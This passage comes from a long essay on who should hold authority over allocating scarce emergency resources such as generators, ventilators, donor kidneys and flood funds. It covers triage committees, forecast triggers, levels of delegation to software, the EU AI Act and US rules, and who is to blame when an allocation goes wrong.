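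Spangler and colleagues could judge the overrides because an ambulance crew or a hospital later examined most of the patients who had to wait. Generator plans can't be judged this way, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the generators had gone elsewhere. A county that distributes generators once a year would also never collect close to 1,245 cases.

Drills can make up for some of this, because organisers can repeat the same shortage with different lists. Hou and colleagues cite a simulated cardiac emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and recall got worse. On the night of a storm, people will probably look for a district missing from the list only if they have rehearsed that step. Hou and colleagues also cite research showing that people who only monitor an automated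 system notice its failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves, which is a reason to run some drills without the software.

Drill organisers could remove every plan that serves one district and see whether anyone notices. They could then time how long it takes to get a new list and find out whether the coordinator's superiors support her when she refuses the old one.

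## Who should hold the authority to decide, and when can it be delegated?

A coordinator can refuse a list of plans only if someone with more authority will back her. Emergency services, hospitals and aid funds settled who holds that authority long before they had software, and did so in different ways. Some also make decisions before an emergency starts, so that nobody has to deliberate during it.

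### Four arrangements that need no machine

| What is scarce | Who proposes | Who screens | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews and equipment at one incident | Operations staff | Planning, logistics and safety staff | The incident commander | The official who appointed the commander |
| Fire crews wanted by several American wildfires | The commander of each fire | Dispatch and coordination centres | A multi-agency group, when there are too few crews | The agencies represented in the group |
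| Ventilators in a hospital | Treating doctors | Triage officers or a triage committee, using a protocol | The officers or committee, or the treating doctors if the committee only advises | An appeal body, if there is one |
| Money in the United Nations' central emergency fund | UN agencies and the UN's coordinator in the country | The fund's secretariat | The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator | The UN Secretary-General |

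Incident command puts one person in charge of an incident. Her staff draft a plan and check that they have the people and supplies for it, and she approves it. In a large American wildfire, the agency responsible for the land usually gives the commander a written delegation that sets out what she may decide and what she must refer back.

This works less well when several incidents compete, because each commander knows her own fire best and wants crews for it. When crews run short, American fire agencies therefore move the decision from the commanders to a group of agency representatives, who can each commit their own agency's resources. The group ranks the fires and assigns the crews. Triage committees, which apply rationing rules to patients and are separate from the treating clinicians, exist for much the same reason, since a doctor owes her loyalty to the patient in front of her.

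People can die because authority is unclear, even when everyone means well. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (2025) cites research on Hurricane Katrina in which misalignment between federal, state and local authorities substantially delayed aid and evacuation. A better list of options would not have settled which authority was in charge.

Software can take over much of the proposing and screening without changing who formally decides, but screening can determine much of the outcome. In Jordan, aid agencies have for years relied partly on the Vulnerability Assessment Framework, which compares refugee households by income, debt, health, housing and caregiving burdens (Undark, 2026). The framework involves no AI, but whoever chose those categories influenced which families get help.

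The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of categories. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by a consortium of European science academies for the European Commission, describes a comparison of two vulnerability rankings of the communes of Burkina Faso. One used an index whose structure came from theory, and the other used an index whose structure was derived statistically from the data. Both used the same datasets, but many of the communes ranked most vulnerable in the first were among the least vulnerable in the second. A fund manager who approves a distribution based on either ranking has the authority to decide, but the analyst who chose the method may have had more influence on where the money goes. The person or body accountable for the distribution should therefore choose the method.

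### What American states wrote down about ventilators

Some American states have published rules for rationing ventilators, but not all of these rules specify a decision-maker. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, searched for the public guidelines of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, last checking on 10 May 2020. They found 26 states with specific instructions for allocating ventilators to adults. Of those, 15 recommended that each hospital form a triage committee, with members such as critical care physicians, senior nurses and medical ethicists. The other 11 did not discuss who should decide.

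That is a serious gap, because nearly all of the 26 gave detailed instructions on how to decide. Twenty-four recommended an objective scoring system, and 22 discussed taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. In a state that names no decision-maker, a doctor might know that her patient scored last but not whether she is the one who has to act on the score.

None of the guidelines set out plans for the state to check how hospitals used them, mentioned legislation to enforce them, or discussed whether anyone had validated them. Thirteen reported involving the community in writing the rules. Because states wrote their rules separately, the same patient could be ranked differently across a state border. Piscitello and colleagues give the example of a patient with an organ failure score of 6 and an illness likely to kill within a year, who would have had intermediate priority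 in Pennsylvania and high priority in neighbouring New York.

States and doctors kept revising these rules, so the count describes one moment in the pandemic. California issued new guidelines in late June 2020, weeks after the search ended. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) reports that New York had already revised its 2007 draft in 2015, partly to reflect the public's values.

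Other revisions came from outside pressure. *No protocol and no liability* reports that the federal Office for Civil Rights reviewed Alabama's 2010 guidelines, which allegedly discriminated by intellectual disability and age. The state's current version includes only clinical considerations. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* describes a similar change to a guideline by White and Lo, which was updated in April 2020 over concerns that it broke anti-discrimination law. The new version was hard to turn into instructions for individual patients. A body with the power to overrule a guideline can therefore remove an unfair criterion and still leave the hospital without a usable rule.

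### Setting up triage in San Diego

*Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19* (Devereaux, Yang and colleagues, 2020), written by people who took part in the work, describes how more than 100 clinicians, ethicists, health officials and others prepared 22 hospitals in San Diego County, California, for rationing without waiting for the state. The preparation took three weeks.

The first question was who could declare that rationing had started. If neither the state nor the federal government did so, the county's elected leaders and its public health officer would. Devereaux and colleagues report that the health systems began cooperating quickly once this was settled. The declaration suspends the usual practice of treating whoever comes first. A hospital that suspended it alone might turn away patients whom a hospital across town could have treated.

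Each health system then named triage officers. An officer or team would consist of a senior critical care physician and a second doctor or nurse with critical care experience, and would apply a written protocol instead of relying on clinical judgment alone. Appeals were possible if someone departed from the approved process or if a clinician requested a reassessment because of new clinical information. These grounds let a doctor correct a mistake about a patient but didn't cover a family's objection to the rule itself. A committee that included clergy, lawyers, and community health advocates heard drafts of the rules and commented on their fairness, which gave some outsiders a say before the rules affected any patient.

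The organisers also tested the system in video exercises, where more than 70 people at a time applied the protocol to five invented cases. The exercises showed that hospital leaders needed more than the county totals they had been seeing for beds, staff and ventilators. The leaders asked to see one another's figures so that they could send supplies to a neighbouring hospital before it ran out, and the organisers fixed the problem. Such sharing can make rationing unnecessary, and no triage officer working inside one hospital could arrange it.

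The account gives no results for patients triaged under the protocol, so it can't show whether the officers would have chosen well or consistently. However, the county used the same structure to help allocate early supplies of the antiviral remdesivir. The account also shows that a region can assign authority within weeks if its institutions already trust one another, and Devereaux and colleagues call that trust necessary.

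### Nineteen meetings in Alcorcón

The Alcorcón Foundation University Hospital, near Madrid, had to choose among patients. Its triage committee met 19 times between 19 March and 14 April 2020, and Herreros, Ruiz de Luna and colleagues (2022) reviewed the committee's records in *Operation of a triage committee for advanced life support*. Spain had no national or regional triage guidelines then, so the hospital wrote its own criteria, based on life expectancy, how independently the patient had lived, and the chance of recovery.

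Every day the Covid-19 team proposed a list of patients who might need advanced life support. At noon the committee checked what equipment was free or could be freed by transferring patients, and went through the list. At a typical meeting, five doctors reviewed nine patients and named three as candidates for life support. The committee also assessed stable patients so the wards would know what to do if one got worse overnight. It only advised, and the treating doctors made the final decision.

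Over the whole period, the committee assessed 181 patients and classed 75 as candidates. Of the 24 patients who later received life support, 22 were candidates. Herreros and colleagues conclude that doctors almost always respected the committee's decisions.

I think the figures support a weaker conclusion. Only 22 of the 75 candidates received life support, probably because many never needed it, and the same must be true of many of the 106 others. To tell whether doctors followed the advice, we would need to know how many of the non-candidates who needed life support were refused it, and the study doesn't report that. Doctors may have overridden the advice for the two non-candidates who received life support, or the committee may have reassessed them, since it had marked 12 non-candidates for reassessment if they got worse.

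Herreros and colleagues also argue that the committee fulfilled its purpose because the candidates were younger and healthier than the non-candidates. That difference shows that the committee applied its criteria, but not that the criteria were right or its predictions accurate. Within a month, 15 percent of candidates and 22 percent of non-candidates had died, but these figures can't establish either point because the classification itself affected who could get treatment.

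The committee was less independent than the usual definition requires. Its meetings usually included two intensive care doctors and one from the Covid-19 team, who presumably knew some of the patients. That gave the committee information an outsider would lack, but it weakened the separation meant to protect doctors from choosing among their own patients. Patients and relatives had almost no part in the decisions. Herreros and colleagues call this one of the main problems and suggest asking seriously ill people about their wishes in advance. This would respect patients who don't want life support, but it would give no say to those who want it and are refused.

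The evidence on triage scores is a good reason for a hospital not to replace the noon meeting with one. Fiest, Krewulak and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak*, reviewed 52 triage protocols. A common test of such a score is how often it rates a patient who dies as higher risk than one who survives. Results ranged from 51 percent, hardly better than chance, to about 86 percent for a machine-learning model. In the study that tested that model, a simple bedside score reached 83 percent.

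Even Ontario's widely studied influenza protocol would often have made the worst kind of error, refusing intensive care to patients who survived. Across several studies, between 27 and 75 percent of the patients it would have refused survived. Many protocols allow for mistakes by requiring reassessment after a few days, but that mostly helps patients who were treated the first time. Somebody therefore needs the authority to depart from the score at the first assessment.

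### Letting a forecast release the money

An emergency may not leave time to deliberate, but people can deliberate beforehand and set a pre-agreed trigger, a condition that releases resources when it is met. The officials who sign the plan have then already made the decision, and the forecast only determines when it takes effect.

The United Nations used a trigger of this kind in Bangladesh in 2020, for monsoon floods on the Jamuna river. The plan had two thresholds. Aid agencies would start preparing when a forecast about ten days ahead gave a more than 50% chance of a flow normally expected once in five years. The UN's central emergency fund would pay when a national forecast about five days ahead put the river well above the official danger level. The Emergency Relief Coordinator had approved the arrangement beforehand. In July the forecasts crossed both thresholds, and the fund released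 about $5.2 million to three UN agencies before the flood reached its peak. Severe flooding followed, so the case did not test how the UN would account for a false alarm.

Any scheme like this will produce false alarms eventually, and the threshold determines how many. Suppose acting early costs *C* and prevents losses of *L* if the flood comes. If *p* is the probability of the flood, acting is worthwhile on average when

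*p* > *C* / *L*

If a plan costs $1 million and would prevent $4 million of flood losses, it should release the money when the forecast probability of a flood reaches 25 percent. Even if the forecasts are accurate, three out of four releases made at just that level will not be followed by a flood. An official who had to decide each time might hesitate to release money again after the second false alarm. Signing the plan in advance protects her from that, provided the funders understood what they were agreeing to. Some of the spending also does good without a flood, because poor families can still use the cash.

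A missed event is worse, and Malawi's drought insurance initially missed one. For the 2015–16 season the government bought cover from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union. Its model uses satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people a drought will affect, and the insurance pays when the estimate is high enough. Millions of people needed food and the government declared an emergency, but the estimate was too low for a payout because the model assumed a slower-growing maize than many farmers had planted. A review corrected this, and the insurer agreed to pay about $8 million, months after the declaration.

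The same thing could happen to a flood plan, even though Malawi's trigger used observed rainfall instead of a forecast. The threshold may be sound while an assumption behind it is wrong, and people on the ground will often notice the error first. According to SAPEA, models trained on historical data may also fail as climate change and other human activity alter the patterns they rely on.

The people who set a trigger should therefore give their approval an end date, so that somebody has to review the threshold. They should also name an official who can release money when the trigger has not been met, and say what evidence she needs. It is less clear that anyone should be able to stop a payment once the trigger is met. If an official can withhold the money whenever she doubts the forecast, the people it was meant for would again depend on her judgment under pressure, which the scheme was supposed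 to avoid.

### Rules for clear cases and people for the rest

A trigger handles one decision, but some authorities face thousands of similar ones. Most are fairly easy, and an authority could let a rule settle those. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, using kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. Kidneys deteriorate during the search for a recipient, so these decisions have a deadline.

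The organisation responsible normally offers a kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority. If it expects many refusals, it can skip ahead and offer the kidney to someone likely to accept quickly. This is unfair to the patients it passes over, but keeping to the order risks leaving the kidney unused, and nearly 30 percent of recovered kidneys are never transplanted.

Let *p* be the probability that someone among the first 100 offers accepts the kidney. Pollack and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order, and a cost of β to taking an easy one out of it. The expected costs are then

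keep the order: 1 − *p*  skip ahead: β*p*

Keeping the order is better when *p*, the chance of early acceptance, is at least 1 / (1 + β). The researchers set β at 0.5, which treats losing a kidney as twice as bad as skipping people unnecessarily and gives a threshold of two-thirds. Setting β at 1 would lower the threshold to one-half. A kidney with a 60 percent chance would be offered out of order under the first setting and in order under the second. The data can't show which setting is right, so the body accountable for the waiting list should choose β.

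Since nobody knows *p* exactly, two models made of readable rules each estimate the range in which it probably lies. If the whole range is on one side of the threshold, the model recommends an action, and otherwise it abstains. When the two models conflict or both abstain, the program sends the case to a reviewer. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, the rules settled 93.5 percent of cases and left 1,393 for review.

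The program can be wrong about a settled case, so this division of labour may be less efficient than it looks. Suppose a rule covers a large group of kidneys, half of which found a taker early. The program's estimate of that share might range from 45 to 55 percent. Because the whole range is below two-thirds, the program would take every kidney in the group out of order, including the half that didn't need it. The researchers report that their program performed very much like a larger model that was right about 80 percent of the time. "Settled" means only that the program is confident about which action is better on average for kidneys of a certain type.

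The study was also retrospective and used a more complex model in place of a human reviewer, so it is unknown how much a real reviewer would improve decisions in the remaining 6.5 percent of cases. These would be difficult cases, and the reviewer would have only the same donor data unless given more.

Past decisions record what people did, which may not be what they should have done, so a language-model agent also compared 113 of the rules with medical literature and flagged some for reversal or closer review. This check was exploratory, but it suggests that scarce experts would be better used reviewing rules than approving kidneys one at a time. No panel could review all 21,574 kidneys, but one could get through 113 readable rules in a few days.

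### Matching the decision-maker to the decision

Several authors have proposed general tests for how much to delegate. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026), which is about corporations, bases the decision on whether the problem is routine, how severe the consequences are, how clear the goals are and how limited the range of solutions is. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, bases it on how well defined a task is, how easily someone can check the result, what harm an error would do and how well the system has done on that type of task before. Under *HAIF*, a system with no record on a type of task gets no high-consequence work of that type, however capable it is in general, and can gain more autonomy only through results at lower levels.

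Neither framework was designed for emergencies, and *HAIF*'s four tests do not cover the time available to decide. The scheme below uses four questions that matter in an emergency: how much is at stake, whether someone can undo a mistake, how long there is to decide, and whether the situation is new.

| Who acts | Stakes and reversibility | Time | Novelty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program, automatically | Small and easy to undo | Any | Routine | Confirming a request for aid and sending it to the right team |
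| A program, under a rule that people approved for this purpose | Large, but people weighed the possible errors beforehand | Too short to deliberate | Foreseen | Releasing flood money on a forecast |
| One officer on duty | Serious | Minutes | Familiar, with facts the program lacks | Sending the next free ambulance |
| A small trained team, with an appeal | Life or death, often irreversible | Hours | Covered by a protocol that needs interpretation | Giving a patient the last ventilator |
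| A full panel that includes people affected | Severe, or people disagree about the aim | Days, or before the emergency | New | Writing the ventilator protocol |

Even the lowest level needs some care. UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, uses a system called CareLine to identify possible duplicates among refugees' messages, categorise requests and help sort them, while staff respond. The agency says this gets requests to the right team faster. A message sent to the wrong team is delayed by a day or two. But if the system wrongly marks a message as a duplicate, the mistake can be reversed only if someone can notice it. If nobody looks at the message again, a family loses its request without anyone deciding against it.

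The four questions can point to different levels of authority. When they do, I would let the stakes determine who has to approve the rule and the time available determine who applies it. For a flood payment worth millions, a panel should review the rule months before the river rises. If the payment decision will have a short deadline, the panel should hold that discussion earlier rather than skip it.

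Decisions about new kinds of situations should move to a higher level, because the people who wrote a rule can't have approved its use in a situation they never considered. The hardest cases are new, serious and urgent. The officer on duty has to act, but she can often choose a step that keeps other options open. In the region with 12 generators, the coordinator could use her own authority to dispatch the six that all the near-optimal plans have in common, and leave the other six to a panel that meets within hours. If people in C would die during the wait, she should send some of the remaining six there at once and explain afterwards.

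Whether a decision can be delegated should also depend on whether people agree about its aim, even when the stakes look modest. In *Decision-Making and AI in Public Service*, Pardo and Bray (2023) distinguish three kinds of decisions: those that law and policy largely prescribe, open-ended ones, and those in which people share no target outcome. Where rules prescribe the answer, an agency can compare people working alone with people using a program and measure the improvement. When people share no target, there is no agreed standard for improvement, so good test results don't justify delegating the decision.

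Once an agency has chosen a level, it should write down who holds the authority. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for medical teams in time-critical events, found that participants worried about how such tools would affect their authority and liability. It suggests that policies may have to cover the members of a team separately. For example, a nurse who sees a recommendation first needs to know whether she may act on it or has to wait for the doctor. (What the law allows an agency to delegate is a separate matter.)

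### The academies' objections

SAPEA's review is a demanding test for any such scheme because it sets out where crisis managers should not use AI. Eight experts wrote it in under six months at the request of the European Commission's emergency coordination centre. They describe three levels of human control: a person must approve each action, supervises a system that acts within set limits, or plays no routine part. The levels in the table fit these fairly well, since an ambulance dispatcher approves each action and a forecast trigger acts within limits.

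The experts mainly warn against referring morally difficult decisions and trade-offs to an AI tool. They argue that many of the values involved are too abstract to formalise, that a program can't take part in democratic deliberation, and that its mandate for such decisions is questionable. The second level of the scheme is consistent with this warning, because people weigh the cost of false alarms against the harm of acting late when they choose the threshold for a flood trigger. The review also lists forecast-based financing among the areas where AI is useful. Its warning applies fully to a program that sets its own threshold, or that keeps using an old one after circumstances have changed.

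The review also advises against relying on AI in unprecedented crises and where local knowledge is essential, which supports referring new situations to a higher authority. The scheme would be better if it adopted an idea the review borrows, that a system's designers should specify both where it can work and where it ought to work, and let it operate only where the two overlap. For example, a hospital could have a program that accurately predicts which patients will die and still decide that the program should never take anyone off a ventilator.

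The review found extensive work on levels of control for weapons, cars and health care, but apparently none on which levels are adequate for different uses in crisis management. A likely reason, given in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025), is that people rarely use AI openly to make decisions in such crises. The scheme above therefore rests on argument and on similar cases. An agency that adopted it should expect to move some decisions up or down after its first few drills.

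### Queues that never reject anyone

Nowak's rule for humanitarian aid is simpler than a five-level scheme. A system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone. Nowak connects this rule to the consequences of mistakes, writing that technology can change aid work fastest where an error wastes a trip, but must change it slowly where an error leaves a person without aid.

The National's opinion article *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026) describes two cases that show why the rule is attractive. Razia, a woman in a Rohingya refugee camp in Bangladesh, was wrongly struck from a food register. A chatbot checked her case and passed it to a human decision-maker, and she was back on the register within a day. An automated welfare system cut off Azmat, an elderly man, when he could not update his fingerprints or other biometric data, and he had no person to turn to.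 The cases differed in whether the system led to someone with the power to fix the problem, though two cases in an opinion piece can't show how often either outcome occurs.

The rule works well for eligibility, where accepting one person doesn't exclude another. A version of it would have improved Malawi's drought insurance. A high estimate from the model could have released money automatically, while a low one would only have referred the decision to a person.

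The rule works less well when the stock is fixed, because a low enough place in the queue then amounts to a refusal. An agency can still keep the rule's purpose by having a named person approve the line below which people get nothing, so that somebody has made the refusal and can be asked to defend it. That person should look closely at the cases on either side of the line, where small errors change the outcome. People below the line need to know their position and whom they can ask to review it.

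### Ninety seconds to act

Some emergencies leave almost no time for a person to decide. Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the National Operations Center in the United Arab Emirates, said at a panel in May 2026 that teams there often had just 90 seconds to act against missiles and drones (Khaleej Times, *'People make the call'*, 2026). He would automate low-level responses and the handling of routine disruptions such as power cuts, but keep people in charge when the consequences are serious.

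Ninety seconds is about how long the Swedish ambulance dispatchers typically needed to choose between patients, even with the program's risk scores in front of them. Although the tasks are very different, the comparison suggests that 90 seconds is enough time for a person to confirm or stop a rehearsed action, but not to weigh a new trade-off between two groups of people. Nearly all of the deliberation has to happen beforehand, in deciding what to protect first and when to hold back.

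The panel's example shows why its members still want a person involved in the decision. Operators tracking an incoming threat had to delay intercepting it because there were civilians underneath. Involving a person is worth the lost seconds if she may notice something like this that the rule leaves out. If she has only a few seconds, she can't, and the choice is between an automatic rule and no response. A public authority could reasonably prefer the rule, but it would have to decide in advance what the system should do when there are people below, and make sure the system can detect them.

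## What does the law require, and who answers for a wrong allocation?

Officials need legal grounds to act on a program's advice. In February 2026, Sujit Mohanty of the United Nations' disaster risk office said that an Indian district magistrate deciding whom to evacuate cannot rely on an app without legal backing, according to Business Standard's *AI usage in disaster management needs legal framework*. He said such apps will remain dashboards without that backing. The magistrate has reason to be careful, since he is the person people can readily blame if the evacuation goes wrong.

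### Emergency uses in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places strict duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, two of which matter most in emergencies. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge whether people are eligible for essential public assistance, including health care, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch first responders, prioritize dispatches or triage emergency patients.

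The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples.

| What the system does | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Recommends where to send staff to contain a wildfire | High-risk |
| Marks a waiting emergency call as life-threatening, for a person to act on | High-risk |
| Ranks applications for income support when resources are limited | High-risk |
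| Interprets weather data to help commanders place crews before a probable fire | Exempt, as preparatory |
| Shows a commander where casualties are, without ranking them | Exempt, as preparatory |
| Transcribes emergency calls | Not a listed use |
| Forecasts which areas may flood | Not a listed use |

A system on the list stays there even if a person makes the final decision. The wildfire tool in the first row only advises staff, but it is high-risk because its purpose is on the list. The provider, whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but never for a system that profiles individuals. A European government that scored people's poverty from their phone records, as Togo did, could not use the exemption. The European Commission would also assess tools that work together as if they were one system, so a company could not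 avoid the rules by splitting a program into parts that look harmless.

The two wildfire tools differ only slightly. Both influence where crews go, and the draft exempts the earlier one partly because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm the result. If they confirm nearly everything, the exempt tool has about as much influence as the high-risk one. These examples may also change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

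### What falls outside

Some allocations that could lead to deaths are probably not on the list. Point 5(a) concerns the eligibility of individual people, and point 5(d) concerns first responders. A program that divides generators among districts may therefore fall under neither, unless national law treats the generator crews as an emergency service.

An aid charity that ranks families to distribute its own donations is outside point 5(a), because it is neither a public authority nor acting for one. If a ministry hired it to run a relief scheme, the same ranking would be high-risk. Point 5(d) is not limited to public authorities and those acting for them, so it could apply to a charity that runs ambulances.

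The Act also applies only to AI, which its recitals distinguish from systems that automatically carry out rules written solely by people. Stanford's vaccine formula would probably not have counted as AI. It is less clear whether optimisation models do. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lists systems based on "search and optimisation" as a type of AI in an annex on certification bodies, but that does not settle whether every optimisation model qualifies.

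Data protection law covers some of what the AI Act leaves out. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. A European charity whose staff approve every ranking without reading it could therefore come under Article 22, even though the AI Act does not class its system as high-risk.

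### Duties of providers and agencies

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may have little effect, since the Swedish ambulance dispatchers made almost no use of a marker that showed when their tool's output was uncertain.

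Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. It requires two people to separately confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, so one officer may act alone on a triage recommendation.

Most of the duties in use fall on the deployer, the body that uses a system under its own authority. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes guidelines on another part of the Act that tie this status to responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. In a fire service, that normally means the service and not the duty officer. Under Article 26, the deployer must:

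- follow the provider's instructions and check that the input data it controls suit the purpose;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider if it may be dangerous;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

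This list closely matches the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for a reviewer, except that it omits time. "Support" might include enough time to think, but an agency could formally comply while giving its staff only seconds per case.

Public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and say how people can complain before they first use most high-risk systems. Under Article 86, a person seriously harmed by a decision has a right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but no right to a new decision.

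Article 46 of the Act makes an exception for urgent cases. Civil protection authorities facing an imminent threat to life may start using a high-risk system before it has passed the usual checks, if they request authorisation during the use or soon afterwards. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the system's outputs. Discarding them does not undo any action crews have already taken, such as driving an ambulance to the wrong house.

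### Later start dates

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment, which entered into force on 27 July according to the National Law Review, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A program that assesses patients clinically and then ranks them may count as a medical device and get the later date. The European Parliament and Council say they postponed the rules because the technical standards and the national bodies needed to apply the rules were delayed.

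Older systems have longer to comply. A public ambulance service that starts using a dispatch program before December 2027 has until 2 August 2030. An older system intended only for private operators never has to comply unless its design changes significantly. An agency buying software in 2026 would do well to write the Article 14 requirements into the contract, because the contract may be the only way to enforce them for several years.

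### American rules for federal agencies

The United States has no comparable statute. Its closest equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025. The memo treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators and provide human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and an agency could plausibly make either case during a disaster.

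Caputo reports that the government's inventory, updated in April 2026, contained 3,611 uses of AI, and that agencies had designated 445 of them as high-impact. But the memorandum governs only federal agencies, so it does not bind a county deciding where to send its generators or a private hospital rationing ventilators. A later administration could also replace it without asking Congress.

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies*, the law professor Diane Hoffmann objects that the required assessments start too late. They cover how to reduce the risks on the assumption that the agency will use AI, when the agency should first ask whether a program belongs in the decision. She wants agencies to examine the interests at stake, how far the decision depends on values, the technology's limits, the role left to people and the legal constraints, and then to seek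 public comment if they still favour using AI. A state could apply her test when writing a ventilator protocol before an emergency, but an office already facing a shortage could not complete it, which is a reason to do it before buying the software.

### Civil-rights limits on rationing

Civil-rights law applies to many of the states and hospitals that the memorandum does not cover. The Americans with Disabilities Act and section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act prohibit disability discrimination, and section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A hospital may consider whether a patient is likely to survive treatment, but it may not give her lower priority because it assumes that life with a disability is worth less. The federal review of Alabama's ventilator guidelines showed that a complaint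 can change a rule without a court judgment.

In 2024 the federal health department issued a regulation applying section 1557 to tools that support decisions about patients, whether automated or not. Hospitals had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. That approach suits rationing better than a law limited to AI, because a paper points table can exclude the same patient that a neural network would.

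An explicit rule is easier to challenge than a hidden one. During the pandemic, Utah, New York and some other states used race or sex as one factor in prioritizing patients for scarce antibody treatments, aiming to save more lives. The Petrie-Flom Center notes that these formulas were simple and open, which allowed opponents to challenge them under anti-discrimination law. A model that produced a similar ranking from postcodes and past medical spending might never be challenged, because outsiders would not know what to object to.

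### Handing public power to others

American constitutional law also limits how far a government can hand its decisions to private companies. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let a private company help run a federal telephone subsidy because the agency kept the final decisions. By the same reasoning, an agency could take recommendations from a vendor's program as long as an official makes the decision. This test concerns who formally decides, so an official who approves every plan in seconds may well satisfy it.

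Due process protects people who already receive a benefit more strongly than people who are asking for one. The government generally cannot take away a benefit to which someone is entitled without notice and a hearing, though courts sometimes allow the hearing afterwards if officials had to act fast. Hoffmann reports that Medicaid patients in Tennessee won a class action whose claims included due-process violations linked to a computerised eligibility system. Someone asking for one of four generators has weaker protection because she may have no legal entitlement to it.

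The main constitutional change of 2026 came on 29 June, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot protect the heads of independent agencies from removal by the president. Caputo reads the decision as concentrating responsibility in the president, which makes it easier for the public to know whom to blame. The decision matters less for emergency allocation than it may seem, because presidents could already dismiss the heads of the federal emergency agency and the health department.

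### The moral crumple zone

All these rules depend on a person being in charge, and that person can be blamed for failures she could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it, even when she had little control over the failure.

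One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. The valve was still open, and the reactor was losing coolant. The operators made mistakes, but the panel's designers had made those mistakes likely.

Elish's argument rests on a few accident histories, which show how blame can shift but not how often it does. Awad, Levine and colleagues provided some experimental support in 2020, when they asked people to judge hypothetical crashes involving partly automated cars. When the human driver and the car both made mistakes, people blamed the car less than the driver. But a family that has lost someone in a real emergency may well blame others besides the person at the screen.

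The idea can also be misused to excuse an officer who ignored a clear warning. To judge whether an officer is a victim of the system, an investigator has to find out what the officer could see, how long she had to decide and what would have happened if she had refused.

### One death, four parties

In the region with 12 generators, an old setting limited every plan to two convoys. Only five of the 15 plans within 10 percent of the best met that limit, and none of the five served district C. The coordinator's screen showed the top three, and she approved (8, 4, 0). Suppose a man in C then dies when his oxygen machine loses power, and one of the plans the setting removed would have sent a generator to his street.

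| Party | What it did | What could have prevented the death |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sold software that removes plans without saying so | A line on the screen naming the limit and the best plan it removed |
| Agency | Left the setting on and trained nobody to look for missing districts | A check of the settings before each storm, and a drill |
| Rule-setter (the regional board) | Told the agency to maximise the number of people helped, with no minimum for any district | Testing the rule on past storms |
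| Officer (the coordinator) | Approved a plan that gave C nothing | Asking why C was missing |

The coordinator is the easiest to blame because her name is on the approval. But she could not see the setting, and refusing all three plans would have left the generators in the depot. If she knew the region and had a few minutes to look, she should answer for not noticing that C was missing. If she had clicked past a warning about C, much more of the fault would be hers.

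The agency should answer first, because it held the decision authority and controlled the setting, the training and the staffing. If the AI Act applied to the program, the agency would also have to show that its overseer had the competence and support that Article 26 requires.

The developer would have a weak defence under Article 14 if it argued that the software worked as configured, because an overseer cannot interpret a list properly if the screen does not show what shaped it. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The man's family could therefore claim compensation if they showed that the program was defective, but a court would have to decide whether a confusing screen is a defect.

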